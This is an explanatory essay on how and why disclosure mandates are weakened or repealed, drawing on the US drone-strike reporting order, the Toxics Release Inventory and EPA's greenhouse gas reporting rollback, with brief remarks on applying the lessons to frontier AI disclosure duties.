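# Why transparency mandates are rolled back, and what would make AI disclosure last

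## What is a transparency mandate, and how can it be undone?

A transparency mandate, or disclosure duty, is a binding requirement that a company or public body report specified information to the public or to a government. For example, listed companies must publish accounts, and factories must report what they emit. Since 2023 several governments have placed similar duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A later government may drop a disclosure duty, but some are far easier to drop than others. On 6 March 2019 President Donald Trump ended a duty to publish deaths from US drone strikes outside war zones, using an order whose operative sentence is nine words long (White House archive). His second administration has been trying since September 2025 to end most of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which requires large emitters to report to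 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it had to start with a proposed rule and a call for comments (EPA, *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, 2025).

The duty to report on drone strikes rested on an executive order, which is a president's instruction to federal agencies. A later president can revoke such an order by signing a new one. The duty to report greenhouse gas emissions rests on a regulation. An agency must normally repeat the procedure it used to make a regulation in order to remove it.

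### The parts of a mandate

Any transparency mandate sets who must disclose, what they must disclose, to whom and how often, who publishes the result and who enforces the duty. The drone-strike duty required the Director of National Intelligence to release an unclassified summary of strikes and deaths by 1 May each year (White House, *Revocation of Reporting Requirement*, 2019). Nobody outside the government could sue to enforce that deadline, because executive orders customarily disclaim any legally enforceable right. The greenhouse gas programme covers about 8,200 emitters (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). They report annually to EPA, which publishes the figures and can seek penalties from companies that fail to file.

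The discloser is the company or public body that must report, and the user is anyone who acts on the information, such as an investor, resident, journalist or regulator. There is often an intermediary between them, and a mandate can fail there while the discloser's duty stays in force. The EPA, for example, compiles a national inventory of greenhouse gases but failed to release it two years in a row, according to *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory* (Lyon, 2026), a blog post from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Emitters still owed their reports in both years. A duty to report AI incidents to one government office would have the same weakness, because it would depend on that office staying open, reading the reports and passing them on.

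### Legal forms, from the hardest to undo to the easiest

The table ranks the forms a disclosure duty can take in the United States by the formal effort needed to end each one. The last row covers voluntary disclosure, which is not a mandate but is the form much AI disclosure has taken.

| Legal form | Who can end it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states |
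| Treaty | In practice, the president | Notice of withdrawal, usually with a waiting period |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | A House majority, usually 60 of 100 senators, and a signature |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it | A new rulemaking that can survive a lawsuit |
| Executive order | The president | A signature |
| Agency guidance | The agency's leadership | A new memo |
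| Contract | The parties | Waiver, renegotiation or expiry |
| Voluntary promise | The discloser | A decision, which it need not announce |

A state legislature can repeal its own statutes, just as Congress can repeal federal ones, but Congress can also displace state statutes, which lawyers call preemption. An EU "regulation" also belongs with the statutes, despite its name, because it is legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt together.

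The constitutional and treaty duties at the top of the table are less secure than they look. The US Constitution requires the government to publish an account of public money "from time to time". But when William Richardson sued to see what the Central Intelligence Agency spent, the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that he had no standing as a taxpayer to bring the case. An ordinary majority could not repeal the duty, but Richardson could not get a court to enforce it. Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, yet presidents have left them without asking the Senate again. The United States is now withdrawing from its international climate commitments, as Lyon notes.

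How a statutory mandate can be undone depends largely on how much of the duty Congress wrote itself and how much it left to an agency. For example, EPA's greenhouse gas proposal would remove the reporting duty outright for most industries. But for most of the oil and gas industry, where, as Chemnick explains, a statute requires the reporting, it would only suspend the duty until 2034.

Guidance is the form of mandate that agencies can change most freely. In 1995 an EPA official wrote a memo, known as "Once In, Always In", on when a factory classed as a major source of toxic air pollution could lose that status. The agency withdrew it with a second memo in 2018, then wrote the new position into a regulation in 2020 (EPA, 2025). The 1995 policy was not a disclosure duty, but officials often follow the same sequence. They reverse a policy in the quickest form available, then put their own version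 in a form that successors will find harder to change.

The 1995 memo lasted more than 22 years, but a regulation on methane charges lasted less than four months. The ranking therefore measures how much work a determined opponent must do, and is a poor guide to whether one will appear.

### How an agency repeals its own regulation

The usual procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, takes written comments from the public, responds to the significant ones and publishes a final rule with an explanation. It can skip steps for "good cause", an exception that courts read narrowly. Repealing a rule follows the same procedure as adopting one. EPA published its greenhouse gas proposal on 16 September 2025 and took comments until 3 November. The first resulting final rule, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting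 Rule for 2025* (2026), extended one year's reporting deadline by seven months and left everything else to "one or more subsequent final actions".

A rollback can then be challenged in court. The leading case concerned car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, on a phased timetable. In 1981, under a new president, it rescinded the requirement. The department no longer expected the rule to do much good. It had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and passengers could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Insurers sued over the decision to rescind.

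The carmakers argued that courts should review the rescission of a rule as leniently as they review an agency's failure to act. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, in an opinion by Justice White (1983). A rescission reverses the agency's own earlier judgement about how best to carry out the law, so the agency owes "a reasoned analysis for the change". The rescission fails if the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to weigh, or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The department had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags, and the Court sent the matter back for further consideration.

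The case suggests that courts can give a reporting rule only limited protection. By 1983 the department had issued about 60 notices on this one requirement, and had imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded it. Procedure slowed these reversals but did not stop them. An agency can also gain years of delay even if it loses the lawsuit. The insurers won, but the devices did not go into cars on time. The department told the appeals court in October 1982 that manufacturers could not practicably comply before September 1985, three years after the date then in the rule.

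A later case made reversals easier to defend. The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on single swearwords in live broadcasts, and an appeals court demanded a fuller explanation because the policy was a change. Justice Scalia (2009), writing for five of the nine justices in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, held that courts should review a change of policy no more strictly than a first decision. The agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons, but it need not persuade a court that those reasons are better than the old ones. Sometimes it must also address its earlier findings of fact, or the effect on people who relied on the old policy.

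That last requirement is probably the most useful part of the ruling for defenders of a disclosure duty. An agency that once found the reports valuable has to address that finding, and investors or state regulators who built their own work on the data can try to show reliance. The agency cannot justify its reversal by citing the election alone. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part in the car safety case, thought a new administration's political philosophy could justify a fresh look at a rule, but *Restoring Reason* (McKarcher, 2008) points out that the majority did not adopt that position. Since 2009 the two views have differed little in practice, because a new administration can weigh the same costs and benefits differently as long as it admits the change and explains it.

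### How Congress can act faster

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so simple majorities suffice, though the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new statute authorises it. Congress has a limited number of session days to act, but the count restarts in the next session for rules it receives near the end of the previous one. A new president with a supportive Congress can therefore cancel many of the rules the previous administration finished in its final months.

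Timing determined which of several EPA rules Congress could disapprove. The agency published its rule on methane charges and the related filings on 18 November 2024. Congress disapproved it on 14 March 2025, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, and companies never had to make the filings due that September. EPA had published two expansions of the greenhouse gas reporting rule in April and May 2024, too early for Congress to disapprove them in the same way, so the agency has to undo them by rulemaking. Disapproval also removes only the regulation, so the statute behind the methane charge stayed in force, and Congress needed separate legislation to delay the charge until 2034.

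A sunset clause ends a law or duty on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents then only have to prevent a renewal vote, instead of assembling the majority they would need to repeal an ordinary statute.

Congress can also block or weaken a rule without changing its text, by forbidding the agency to spend money on it, usually for one budget year at a time, or by giving the agency too little money to check the reports. The disclosure requirement can resume when funding returns, but the data missed in the meantime is not recovered.

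### Ten methods of rollback

A rollback is any deliberate act or omission by officials that reduces what a disclosure duty delivers. The main methods are these:

- Repeal: a legislature strikes out the statute, or an agency withdraws its regulation through a new rulemaking.
- Disapproval by Congress: both houses cancel a recent regulation under the Congressional Review Act, with the president's signature.
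- Revocation: a president or agency head withdraws an order or a guidance document.
- Ceasing to defend a rule in court: the government stops contesting a lawsuit against its own regulation.
- Postponed deadlines: officials move the reporting date and leave the duty on the books.
- Raised thresholds: officials increase the size or quantity at which the duty begins, so that fewer disclosers owe a report.
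- Announced non-enforcement: an agency declares that it will not penalise those who fail to report.
- Withdrawal of staff or funds: the duty remains, without the people who collect, check or publish the reports.
- Withholding or classifying reports: officials hold the information and keep it from the public.
- Lapse: officials let a due date or an expiry date pass and do nothing.

Officials often combine these methods. The Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline for the drone-strike report, Fortune (2019) reported, and the president revoked the requirement about ten months later. In April 1981 the Department of Transportation delayed the car safety rule by a year and proposed at the same time to rescind it. In 2026 EPA postponed its reporting deadline to 30 October and said it would have finished ending the requirement by then, Chemnick reported, so the postponed reports may never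 fall due.

Repeal and revocation produce a dated public document that opponents can quote and sometimes challenge. Because a lapse leaves no such document, an outsider may need a year or more to tell it from an ordinary delay.

A rule can also lose its effect through drift, which happens when the world changes but the rule's text stays the same. A threshold that once covered every important AI model may miss the important ones three years later, even though no official decided to exclude them.

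### When a rollback costs little

Some disclosure duties should be repealed. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2003) sets out to explain why some government disclosure systems improve over time while others "degenerate into costly paperwork exercises". A report that no one reads wastes staff time, and one that duplicates another adds cost but little else. A small firm may also spend more on measuring something than anyone gains from knowing it.

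Officials who want to end a disclosure duty can make these arguments too, so each case needs checking to see whether the information still reaches someone able to act on it.

One justification for ending a mandate is that it duplicates another. In a letter to congressional leaders, the White House defended ending the drone-strike report by pointing to reporting requirements that Congress had since enacted. Human Rights First (2019), a campaign group, replied that those requirements left out critical information. The scope of the two reports supports the group, though their titles don't show the difference. The statutory report covered US military operations, while the revoked one covered strikes by the US government as a whole.

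Another claim is that a report is of no use. EPA argues, in a fact sheet on the 2026 extension, that greenhouse gas reporting has no material impact on its core work. Even if that is right, EPA is only one user, and others may have no second source. Several states are maintaining or expanding their own reporting programmes, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, and the University of Maryland has produced a substitute for the missing national inventory. Some of the information would therefore survive a federal repeal. But if a plant stopped filing in a state with no programme, people living nearby would lose the figure for that plant, even though they could still find a national total.

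## Why do disclosure duties lose political support?

Legal form determines how much work it takes to end a disclosure duty, but it doesn't explain why officials set out to end one or why so few people try to stop them. The usual explanation starts from the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument, in the last chapter of a 1980 book on regulators, that the politics of a rule depend on who pays for it and who gains. Wilson had sent students into government agencies to test the economic theory that industries capture their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

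### Large costs for a few, small gains for many

A disclosure duty usually puts a large cost on each of a few disclosers and gives a small benefit to each of many users. Wilson called the politics of such rules entrepreneurial because they seldom pass unless a politician or campaigner champions the unorganised beneficiaries. Opponents have more reason to organise and many chances to block the rule, so "it may seem astonishing that regulation of this sort is ever passed". The grid in Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) also covers the other combinations, including interest group politics, in which costs and benefits both fall on small groups and organised rivals compete more evenly.

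In an invented example, a disclosure duty costs each of 100 firms 1 million dollars a year and is worth 4 dollars a year to each of 50 million people. The total benefit is 200 million dollars and the total cost is 100 million, so the duty is worth having. But repeal would save each firm 1 million dollars a year, while each beneficiary would lose only 4 dollars. If every firm put 2 per cent of one year's saving into a campaign for repeal, the campaign would have 2 million dollars. The beneficiaries could match that with 4 cents each, but collecting 4 cents from 50 million people is impractical. If only one in a thousand of them contributed, each contributor would have to give 40 dollars to defend a benefit worth 4 dollars a year.

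People who benefit from disclosure would keep the benefit even if they gave nothing to defend it and others paid. The economist Mancur Olson described this collective action problem in 1965. Melnick applies it to clean air, which many people want a little and a few companies must pay heavily for. Voters could punish a politician who sided with the companies, but as Coglianese points out, they have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, while businesses with a lot at stake can offer parties and candidates money.

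Disclosure duties are also vulnerable because disclosers have much to lose besides the effort of paperwork. A report may help a competitor, embarrass a politician before an election or give campaigners grounds to demand expensive changes. Users also tend to undervalue the information. A worker who learns that a chemical at her plant is dangerous in pregnancy may ask for a transfer, but she has little reason to consider how much the same fact matters to her colleagues.

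### Support that depends on a crisis

Governments adopt plenty of these duties anyway. Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007) counted 133 federal measures between 1996 and 2005, according to a review in The American Prospect. The book's fifth chapter, *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, traces many such duties to a crisis. Deaths in sport utility vehicles led to a rollover rating, and the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, led to toxic pollution reporting in the United States. A scandal can temporarily overcome the collective action problem because it makes a scattered public angry about the same thing at the same time. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* argues that this creates an opportunity for reform.

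Legislators working in that window have to compromise with disclosers who have lost ground but still have influence. For example, Congress required nutrition labels on packaged food but exempted restaurants, fast-food outlets and fresh meat, and put dietary supplements under separate, looser rules. Fung and colleagues estimate in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that the exemptions covered about half of what families spent on food. Gaps like these tend to stay open because the public loses interest once the headlines stop, while disclosers still have a stake in the rules.

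Fung and colleagues call a disclosure system sustainable if it improves over time on three measures:

- Scope: the reports cover more of the problem that the duty addresses.
- Accuracy: the information becomes more reliable and of better quality.
- Use: more investors, residents, officials or other users act on it.

A disclosure duty that isn't improved loses value as markets change and disclosers find loopholes. Even improvement does not guarantee results. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 became somewhat more accurate, yet they barely changed what ordinary people did.

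On this account, whether a system improves depends on two possible sources of support, organised users and a group of disclosers who gain from the duty. Fung and colleagues placed their fifteen US cases on a chart with these as its axes. The table gives their forecast and an example for each of the chart's four quadrants.

| | Many disclosers benefit | Few disclosers benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong user groups** | High sustainability: nutrition labels | Moderate: campaign contributions |
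| **Weak user groups** | Low: a proposed duty to report hospital errors | Lowest: union finances |

Many organised groups, from the National Rifle Association to the Sierra Club, use campaign finance reports, but the main people who must file them are sitting members of Congress, who share an interest in revealing less. The rules therefore tighten after a scandal and stall or weaken between scandals.

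The hospital proposal never became a federal duty. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year, and it called for mandatory public reports of the serious ones. Two weeks later 51 per cent of people in a poll had heard of the report, and members of Congress introduced at least seven bills. Associations of doctors and hospitals then opposed any disclosure that named individual hospitals, partly because they feared lawsuits, and the bills stalled within months. According to Fung and colleagues, patients did not push back because each error harmed one person, most people rarely go to hospital, and many victims never learn that an error occurred. Large employers did organise, but they used their purchasing power to press hospitals directly instead of campaigning for a law.

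### Sex-offender notices and union accounts

Fung and colleagues compare two cases in which disclosure duties developed very differently after the crises that prompted them. In Washington State, a series of sexual assaults in the late 1980s, including the murder of a Seattle woman by a man on work release, forced the governor to appoint a task force. It heard from 151 victims, and in January 1990 the legislature required that communities be notified about released sex offenders. Legislators then expanded the law repeatedly. In 1994 they required police to notify the public at least 14 days before a release, and in 1997 they standardised the risk levels and extended the law to kidnappers. By 2005 the law also provided for notices in newspapers and to landlords, hotel guests and schools. Residents had strong reasons to demand more information, the police had little reason to withhold it, and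 the former offenders had almost no political influence. Every other state passed a similar law.

That growth is evidence of political support, but it doesn't show that the notices made anyone safer. Fung and colleagues also describe the laws as highly controversial.

Congress required unions to publish their finances in 1959, after Senate hearings had exposed corruption in the Teamsters and other unions. The reports were meant for union members, but members could hardly use them. Each level of a union filed separately, so a member could not easily follow money from a local branch to the national office. Until 2000, anyone who wanted a report had to visit a Labor Department reading room or order a copy by mail. A typical report from a large union was more than a hundred pages long and could cost $15 or more.

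In 1997 the department answered about 8,000 requests, while the law covered 13 million union members. That is about one request for every 1,600 members, and most users were academics and business groups. Union leaders saw the duty as part of a business attack on the labour movement, and few unions had internal groups strong enough to demand better reports on the members' behalf. The scope of the duty and the accuracy of the reports barely changed in four decades, and in 2000 congressional auditors estimated that a quarter of unions were delinquent in their reporting each year.

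### How a duty can gain supporters

The balance can shift if disclosers no longer unite against the duty. Some food companies came to support federal nutrition labels because one national label was easier than several state ones and helped them sell healthier products. Restaurant associations in Los Angeles at first opposed public hygiene grades, but later fought other restaurateurs' attempts to win exemptions. In the invented example, suppose 30 of the 100 firms earn more from new customers than they spend on reporting. Those firms would stop contributing to the repeal campaign and may use their money to oppose it.

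This kind of support takes time to develop. Fung and colleagues note that disclosers generally see an advantage only after they have accepted the duty and adapted their business to it. In its first years, a new duty therefore imposes costs on firms but has few allies among them.

Intermediaries can shift the balance towards users. A journalist, analyst or campaign group reads the reports once on behalf of thousands of people, so they don't each have to. Reporters in Atlanta, for instance, used mortgage data to expose discrimination by banks. Intermediaries also combine small stakes into large ones. In the invented example, a pension fund acting for 1 million of the beneficiaries would have 4 million dollars a year at stake, four times as much as any single firm. Wilson's entrepreneurial politics would then become a contest between organised groups, which users can win.

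Not every intermediary will take the users' side. Stockbrokers who earn commission on sales, for example, may have reason to keep bad news about a company from their clients.

### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines the same problem outside disclosure, following six reforms that US politicians passed for the general public against organised interests. Most eroded, often without repeal. Patashnik uses the term "smothering" for cases where a reform stays on the books while new policies defeat its purpose, as *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) explains. The 1986 tax reform is the clearest case. Congress removed many special tax breaks but kept the procedures and incentives that had produced them, and by 2005 it had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, according to *Reinventing Reform* (Kamarck).

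Airline deregulation lasted. In 1978 Congress passed a law to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected airlines from competition. Several airlines that had depended on this protection went bankrupt, and new ones appeared that could exist only under the new rules. Within a few years the old system had lost its main defenders, and companies had invested money in the new one.

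Federal purchasing reform in the 1990s had more mixed results. It won support from staff and new technology suppliers, but members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing a scandal than from supporting sensible risks. Kelman, who helped lead the reform, found it hard to disagree with any of Patashnik's analysis.

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) distinguishes self-reinforcing policies, which build their own support, from self-undermining ones. A disclosure duty has trouble becoming self-reinforcing because each user gains little from it. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, argue that the direct beneficiaries of such policies rarely organise. When these policies last, it is typically because they changed institutions or created paid work for service providers, who then defend it. For a disclosure duty, those providers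 could be the auditors who check the reports and the companies that sell the data.

A disclosure duty can also lose support if firms spend two years building a reporting system before anyone can read a report. US Social Security had the same problem at first. Workers began paying the tax in 1937, but the original law put off monthly pensions until 1942, and the programme's supporters grew worried about its survival. In 1939 Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous.

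### When nobody uses the reports

A duty may also lose support because it doesn't work. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case that mandated disclosure fails. They argue that it requires ordinary people to master unfamiliar and complicated choices, and that most people don't read what they receive or can't use it if they do. Every new disclosure also competes with all the others for attention. Lawmakers keep adopting disclosure mandates because they look cheap and offend few people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms would help much, and think lawmakers should largely abandon the method.

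In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil accept that some disclosure systems were costly failures. According to the review in The American Prospect, reports on drinking water were too complex for most customers, and notices of plant closures came too late for workers to change the decision. Fung, Graham and Weil also found systems that worked, usually because people saw the information when they were making a choice. After Los Angeles required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C, restaurants with poor grades lost business and hospital admissions for food contamination fell.

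Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is strongest for documents addressed to consumers, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. It has less force against reports that regulators, analysts or journalists read, since a few expert readers can be enough to change what a company does. But it helps explain why mandates are rolled back. If nobody uses a report, nobody will notice when it stops, and those required to publish it can truthfully call it a waste of money.

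### How well the theory holds up

Nobody knows how often disclosure duties decay, because the evidence comes from cases researchers hand-picked. Fung, Graham and Weil call their cases a "carefully chosen array", and they developed their explanation from the same systems they used to illustrate it. DeLong notes in *Models of Regulation* that Wilson didn't select the agencies in his book systematically either.

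Some of the chart's placements are also debatable. Hospital errors are grouped with the cases where disclosers benefit, although doctors and hospitals led the opposition. The sex-offender laws count as supported by disclosers only if the police are the disclosers, but Fung and colleagues describe the former offenders as the true disclosers. A researcher who already knows how a case turned out can easily find the support, or lack of it, that would explain the result.

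The three measures track whether a duty improves, not whether it survives, which is a larger problem for anyone studying rollback. Union reporting is in the part of the chart with the worst prospects for improvement, yet the duty was still in force more than 40 years after Congress created it. Wilson's logic may help explain this, because nobody has much reason to attack a duty that places little burden on disclosers and gives users little information. Opponents have more to gain from repealing a demanding duty, so improving a duty could even shorten its life unless its support also grows.

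The union case also shows how much can depend on who holds office. In 2003 Elaine Chao, the labor secretary under President George W. Bush, required far more detailed reports and extended the duty to smaller unions. The support came from non-union businesses. Neither union officers nor members had campaigned for the change, and some long-standing advocates of union democracy opposed it. Chao used powers that the 1959 law gave the secretary, and a successor with different allies could use the same powers to reverse the change.

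Research on other kinds of policy suggests that elections have a measurable effect. Patashnik and Zelizer report a finding by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that a US spending programme has a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, or nearly 10 per cent over the decade. The risk rises when a later Congress differs in party make-up from the one that created the programme. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that later Congresses are more likely to amend a law if many members voted against it. Neither study separates out disclosure duties, and an amendment can strengthen a law. Still, both point to a cause beyond the balance between disclosers and users, because a new majority can end a programme even if its costs and benefits have not changed.

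Wilson's argument fits least well when the government has to report on its own conduct. Officials who dislike the reporting don't need to lobby anyone if they also control the rule. President Trump needed no industry lobbying to revoke the drone-strike reporting requirement, and the human rights groups that objected had no vote in Congress to contest and no proposed rule to comment on.

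## What happened to pollution reporting?

Two US rollbacks of pollution reporting by factories and power plants went very differently. In December 2006, EPA weakened the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of toxic pollution from individual plants, and Congress restored it just over two years later. Thirteen months after proposing to end most of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, EPA had neither finished the repeal nor collected the next set of reports.

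### How the Toxics Release Inventory lost data and got it back

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The following August a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Under the act, manufacturers that have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release. EPA must put the reports in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress wrote most of the duty itself, so EPA could change the details but not abolish the inventory.

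A facility normally files a long form for each chemical, giving the quantities it released, treated and recycled. EPA also allows a short form, which names the chemical but gives no quantities. Before 2006 a facility could use the short form if its total waste of a chemical was no more than 500 pounds a year. In December 2006 EPA raised that limit to 5,000 pounds for facilities that released no more than 2,000 pounds of the chemical into the environment.

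EPA wanted to reduce paperwork, and expected to lose details of less than 1 per cent of the pounds released nationally. By its own figures, the average facility would save less than $900 a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted reports instead of pounds, and estimated in 2007 that more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports could lose their quantities and that over 3,500 facilities could stop giving any quantities at all. The two estimates are compatible because a few very large polluters account for most of the national total. People living beside a small plant could lose the figures for that plant even though the loss would barely affect the national data.

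State governments had the most power to defend the reporting requirements. Their environmental agencies relied on the data, and unlike the scattered public, they had lawyers and a legal interest of their own. Health and environmental groups, researchers and journalists also objected. In May 2006 the House voted to deny EPA the money to finish the rule, but the provision did not become law. EPA did drop a related plan to collect reports only every other year. In November 2007 New York and eleven other states sued to overturn the rule.

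Congress cancelled the 2006 rule before the court could decide the case, through a spending act that President Barack Obama signed in March 2009. The 500-pound limit applied again to the reports due that July. The weaker rule had governed two years of reports.

The defenders had nearly twenty years of published data, and they needed Congress only to cancel an amendment. EPA was still running the database and most facilities were still filing, so restoring the old threshold took little work. But the same groups had failed to stop the rule in 2006. They won after control of both Congress and the presidency changed, by attaching their provision to a spending bill that Congress had to pass. Organised users kept contesting the rule until then, but they probably could not have won without the elections.

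### A greenhouse gas rule that began in a spending bill

The 2009 spending act that rescued the toxics data also funded a new requirement to report greenhouse gas emissions. Congress had first asked for these reports in its 2008 spending act, which set aside at least $3.5 million for EPA to draft a rule covering "all sectors of the economy", according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GHG Reporting Rule Proposal* (2025). The 2009 act added at least $6.5 million and required EPA to publish a final rule by 26 June 2009, but EPA did not publish it until 30 October.

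The rule applies mainly to facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. It also covers suppliers of fossil fuels and sites that store carbon dioxide underground. Those covered calculate their emissions using methods EPA prescribes and file by 31 March for the previous year. EPA checks the reports for errors and usually publishes the data seven to eight months after the deadline.

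EPA gradually expanded the programme to 47 source categories, such as cement plants, refineries and landfills. The 2009 rule included manure from livestock farms, but that category has never produced any data because Congress has repeatedly forbidden EPA to spend money on collecting the reports. The category is still in the regulation, according to a footnote in the repeal proposal (Federal Register, 2025).

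Congress had told EPA to write a reporting rule, but EPA relied on section 114 of the Clean Air Act for the legal power to demand reports. Section 114 lets the agency collect information for the purposes of the act, such as setting emission standards or checking compliance. Under it, EPA "may" require reports, so a later administration could argue that it was not obliged to keep requiring them.

### The case for repeal

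EPA made that argument in September 2025, when it proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories, starting with data for 2025. It said section 114 gave the programme weak support because the agency had never shown a clear intention to use much of the data for regulation. EPA (2025) said its other compulsory reports under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, were tied to possible regulations. It also said that states and other agencies could find more efficient sources of data, and that companies could keep measuring their emissions voluntarily.

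Under the proposal, EPA has already carried out the 2008 instruction. The opposing view is that an order to require reports from the whole economy means little if the agency may stop requiring them once it has published the rule. In a law firm note, Sahay, Pemberton and colleagues (2025) expect lawsuits and point to recent rulings that courts should interpret EPA's powers independently. A court that disagrees with EPA's reading of section 114 would therefore not have to defer to it.

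Oil and gas needed separate treatment because in 2022 Congress added section 136 to the Clean Air Act, requiring EPA to charge large oil and gas facilities for methane emissions above set limits, beginning with emissions in 2024. Because EPA could not calculate the charge without reports, Congress also required the agency to revise its oil and gas reporting rules so that reports would be based on empirical data and cover total methane emissions.

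In July 2025 Congress postponed the methane charge to 2034, and EPA proposes to suspend most oil and gas reporting until then. The agency accepts that section 136 specifically requires these reports, but says it does not need them while there is no charge to calculate. Opponents can answer that the amendment EPA cites changed the date of the charge, not the reporting requirement. Local gas distributors were never subject to the charge, so EPA proposes to end their reports permanently.

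Linking reporting to a charge made the reporting requirement harder to repeal, but it also gave EPA a reason to suspend the requirement once Congress postponed the charge.

### What the reports cost

EPA advertised savings of up to $2.4 billion, a ten-year total with future savings discounted at 3 per cent a year. The annual saving is $303 million for 2025 to 2033, according to EPA's fact sheet on the proposal. That is roughly $37,000 a year for each of about 8,200 reporters.

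The average also hides a large difference between industries.

| Part of the proposal | Annual saving | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend most oil and gas reports until 2034 | $253 million | 83% |
| End reports from industries outside oil and gas | $47 million | 16% |
| End reports from local gas distributors | $3 million | 1% |

Most of the claimed saving therefore comes from the one sector where a statute specifically requires the reports. Permanently ending reports from power plants, steelworks, refineries and all other industries would save $47 million a year. The fact sheet puts no dollar value on the information users would lose, so its figures are not enough to judge whether repeal is worthwhile.

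### Companies that wanted to keep reporting

EPA received more than 50,000 comments, and many of the businesses that wrote asked it to keep all or part of the programme. Beveridge & Diamond report that some of them use the data to comply with foreign laws or to show that their products have a low carbon intensity (low emissions per unit produced). The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for a later deadline but also warned that repeal could take away a trusted reporting route for firms with business overseas, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*.

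Companies that store carbon dioxide underground benefit financially from the reports. They receive a federal tax credit, known as 45Q, for each ton they store, and the Carbon Capture Coalition, which supports the technology, described parts of the reporting programme as "inextricably linked" to the credit. According to NTD's *EPA Moves to Repeal Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting Rules*, Jessie Stolark, the coalition's director, said that repeal would endanger billions of dollars of investment.

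These companies behaved as Fung and colleagues' account of disclosers predicts. They had spent 15 years building reporting systems and had found uses for the results, and they could not recover the setup costs if the mandate were repealed.

Oil and gas companies publicly urged EPA to preserve the programme while privately pressing it to weaken the new methane rules, according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), which draws on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA had tightened those rules in May 2024, as section 136 required. At a private trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst had called the coming revision a "major PR headache" because companies would have to report previously unreported emissions.

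Estimates of the effect vary widely. One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, while another expected an increase of roughly 16 per cent in the spring of 2026. Either way, a company's reported pollution could rise without its emissions changing. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil and gas executives would always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules. Companies with that preference may help save a reporting requirement from repeal while opposing changes that would make the reports accurate.

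### The deadline that kept moving

EPA moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), it expected to finish the larger rule by July, which would have given companies about three months to adjust. But EPA had not issued a final rule by the end of July.

The October deadline never took effect either. On 8 October, EPA moved it to 10 March 2027 through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. Five days later, when the repeal was only a proposal, EPA (2026) announced on its reporting portal that it was still reassessing the programme. It wanted more time to consider comments and wanted companies to benefit from any changes it might make to the requirements for 2025.

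The postponements have already made the programme's data less timely. The reports for 2025 are now due more than eleven months late, only three weeks before the ordinary deadline for 2026 data. If EPA then took its usual seven or eight months to publish, the 2025 figures would come out in October or November 2027, nearly two years after the emissions they describe. Each postponement was easier to adopt than a repeal. EPA reported that every comment on the first extension favoured more time, although the wider proposal was highly contested.

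States can replace some of the missing reports, but several of them based their own rules on the federal one. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities, for example, refer to EPA's measurement methods without specifying which version applies. Beveridge & Diamond warn that the state's provisions could become obsolete if EPA deleted the methods. Maryland, Massachusetts and Minnesota have similar gaps. California, Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington avoid the problem, mostly by adopting the federal text as it stood on a particular date.

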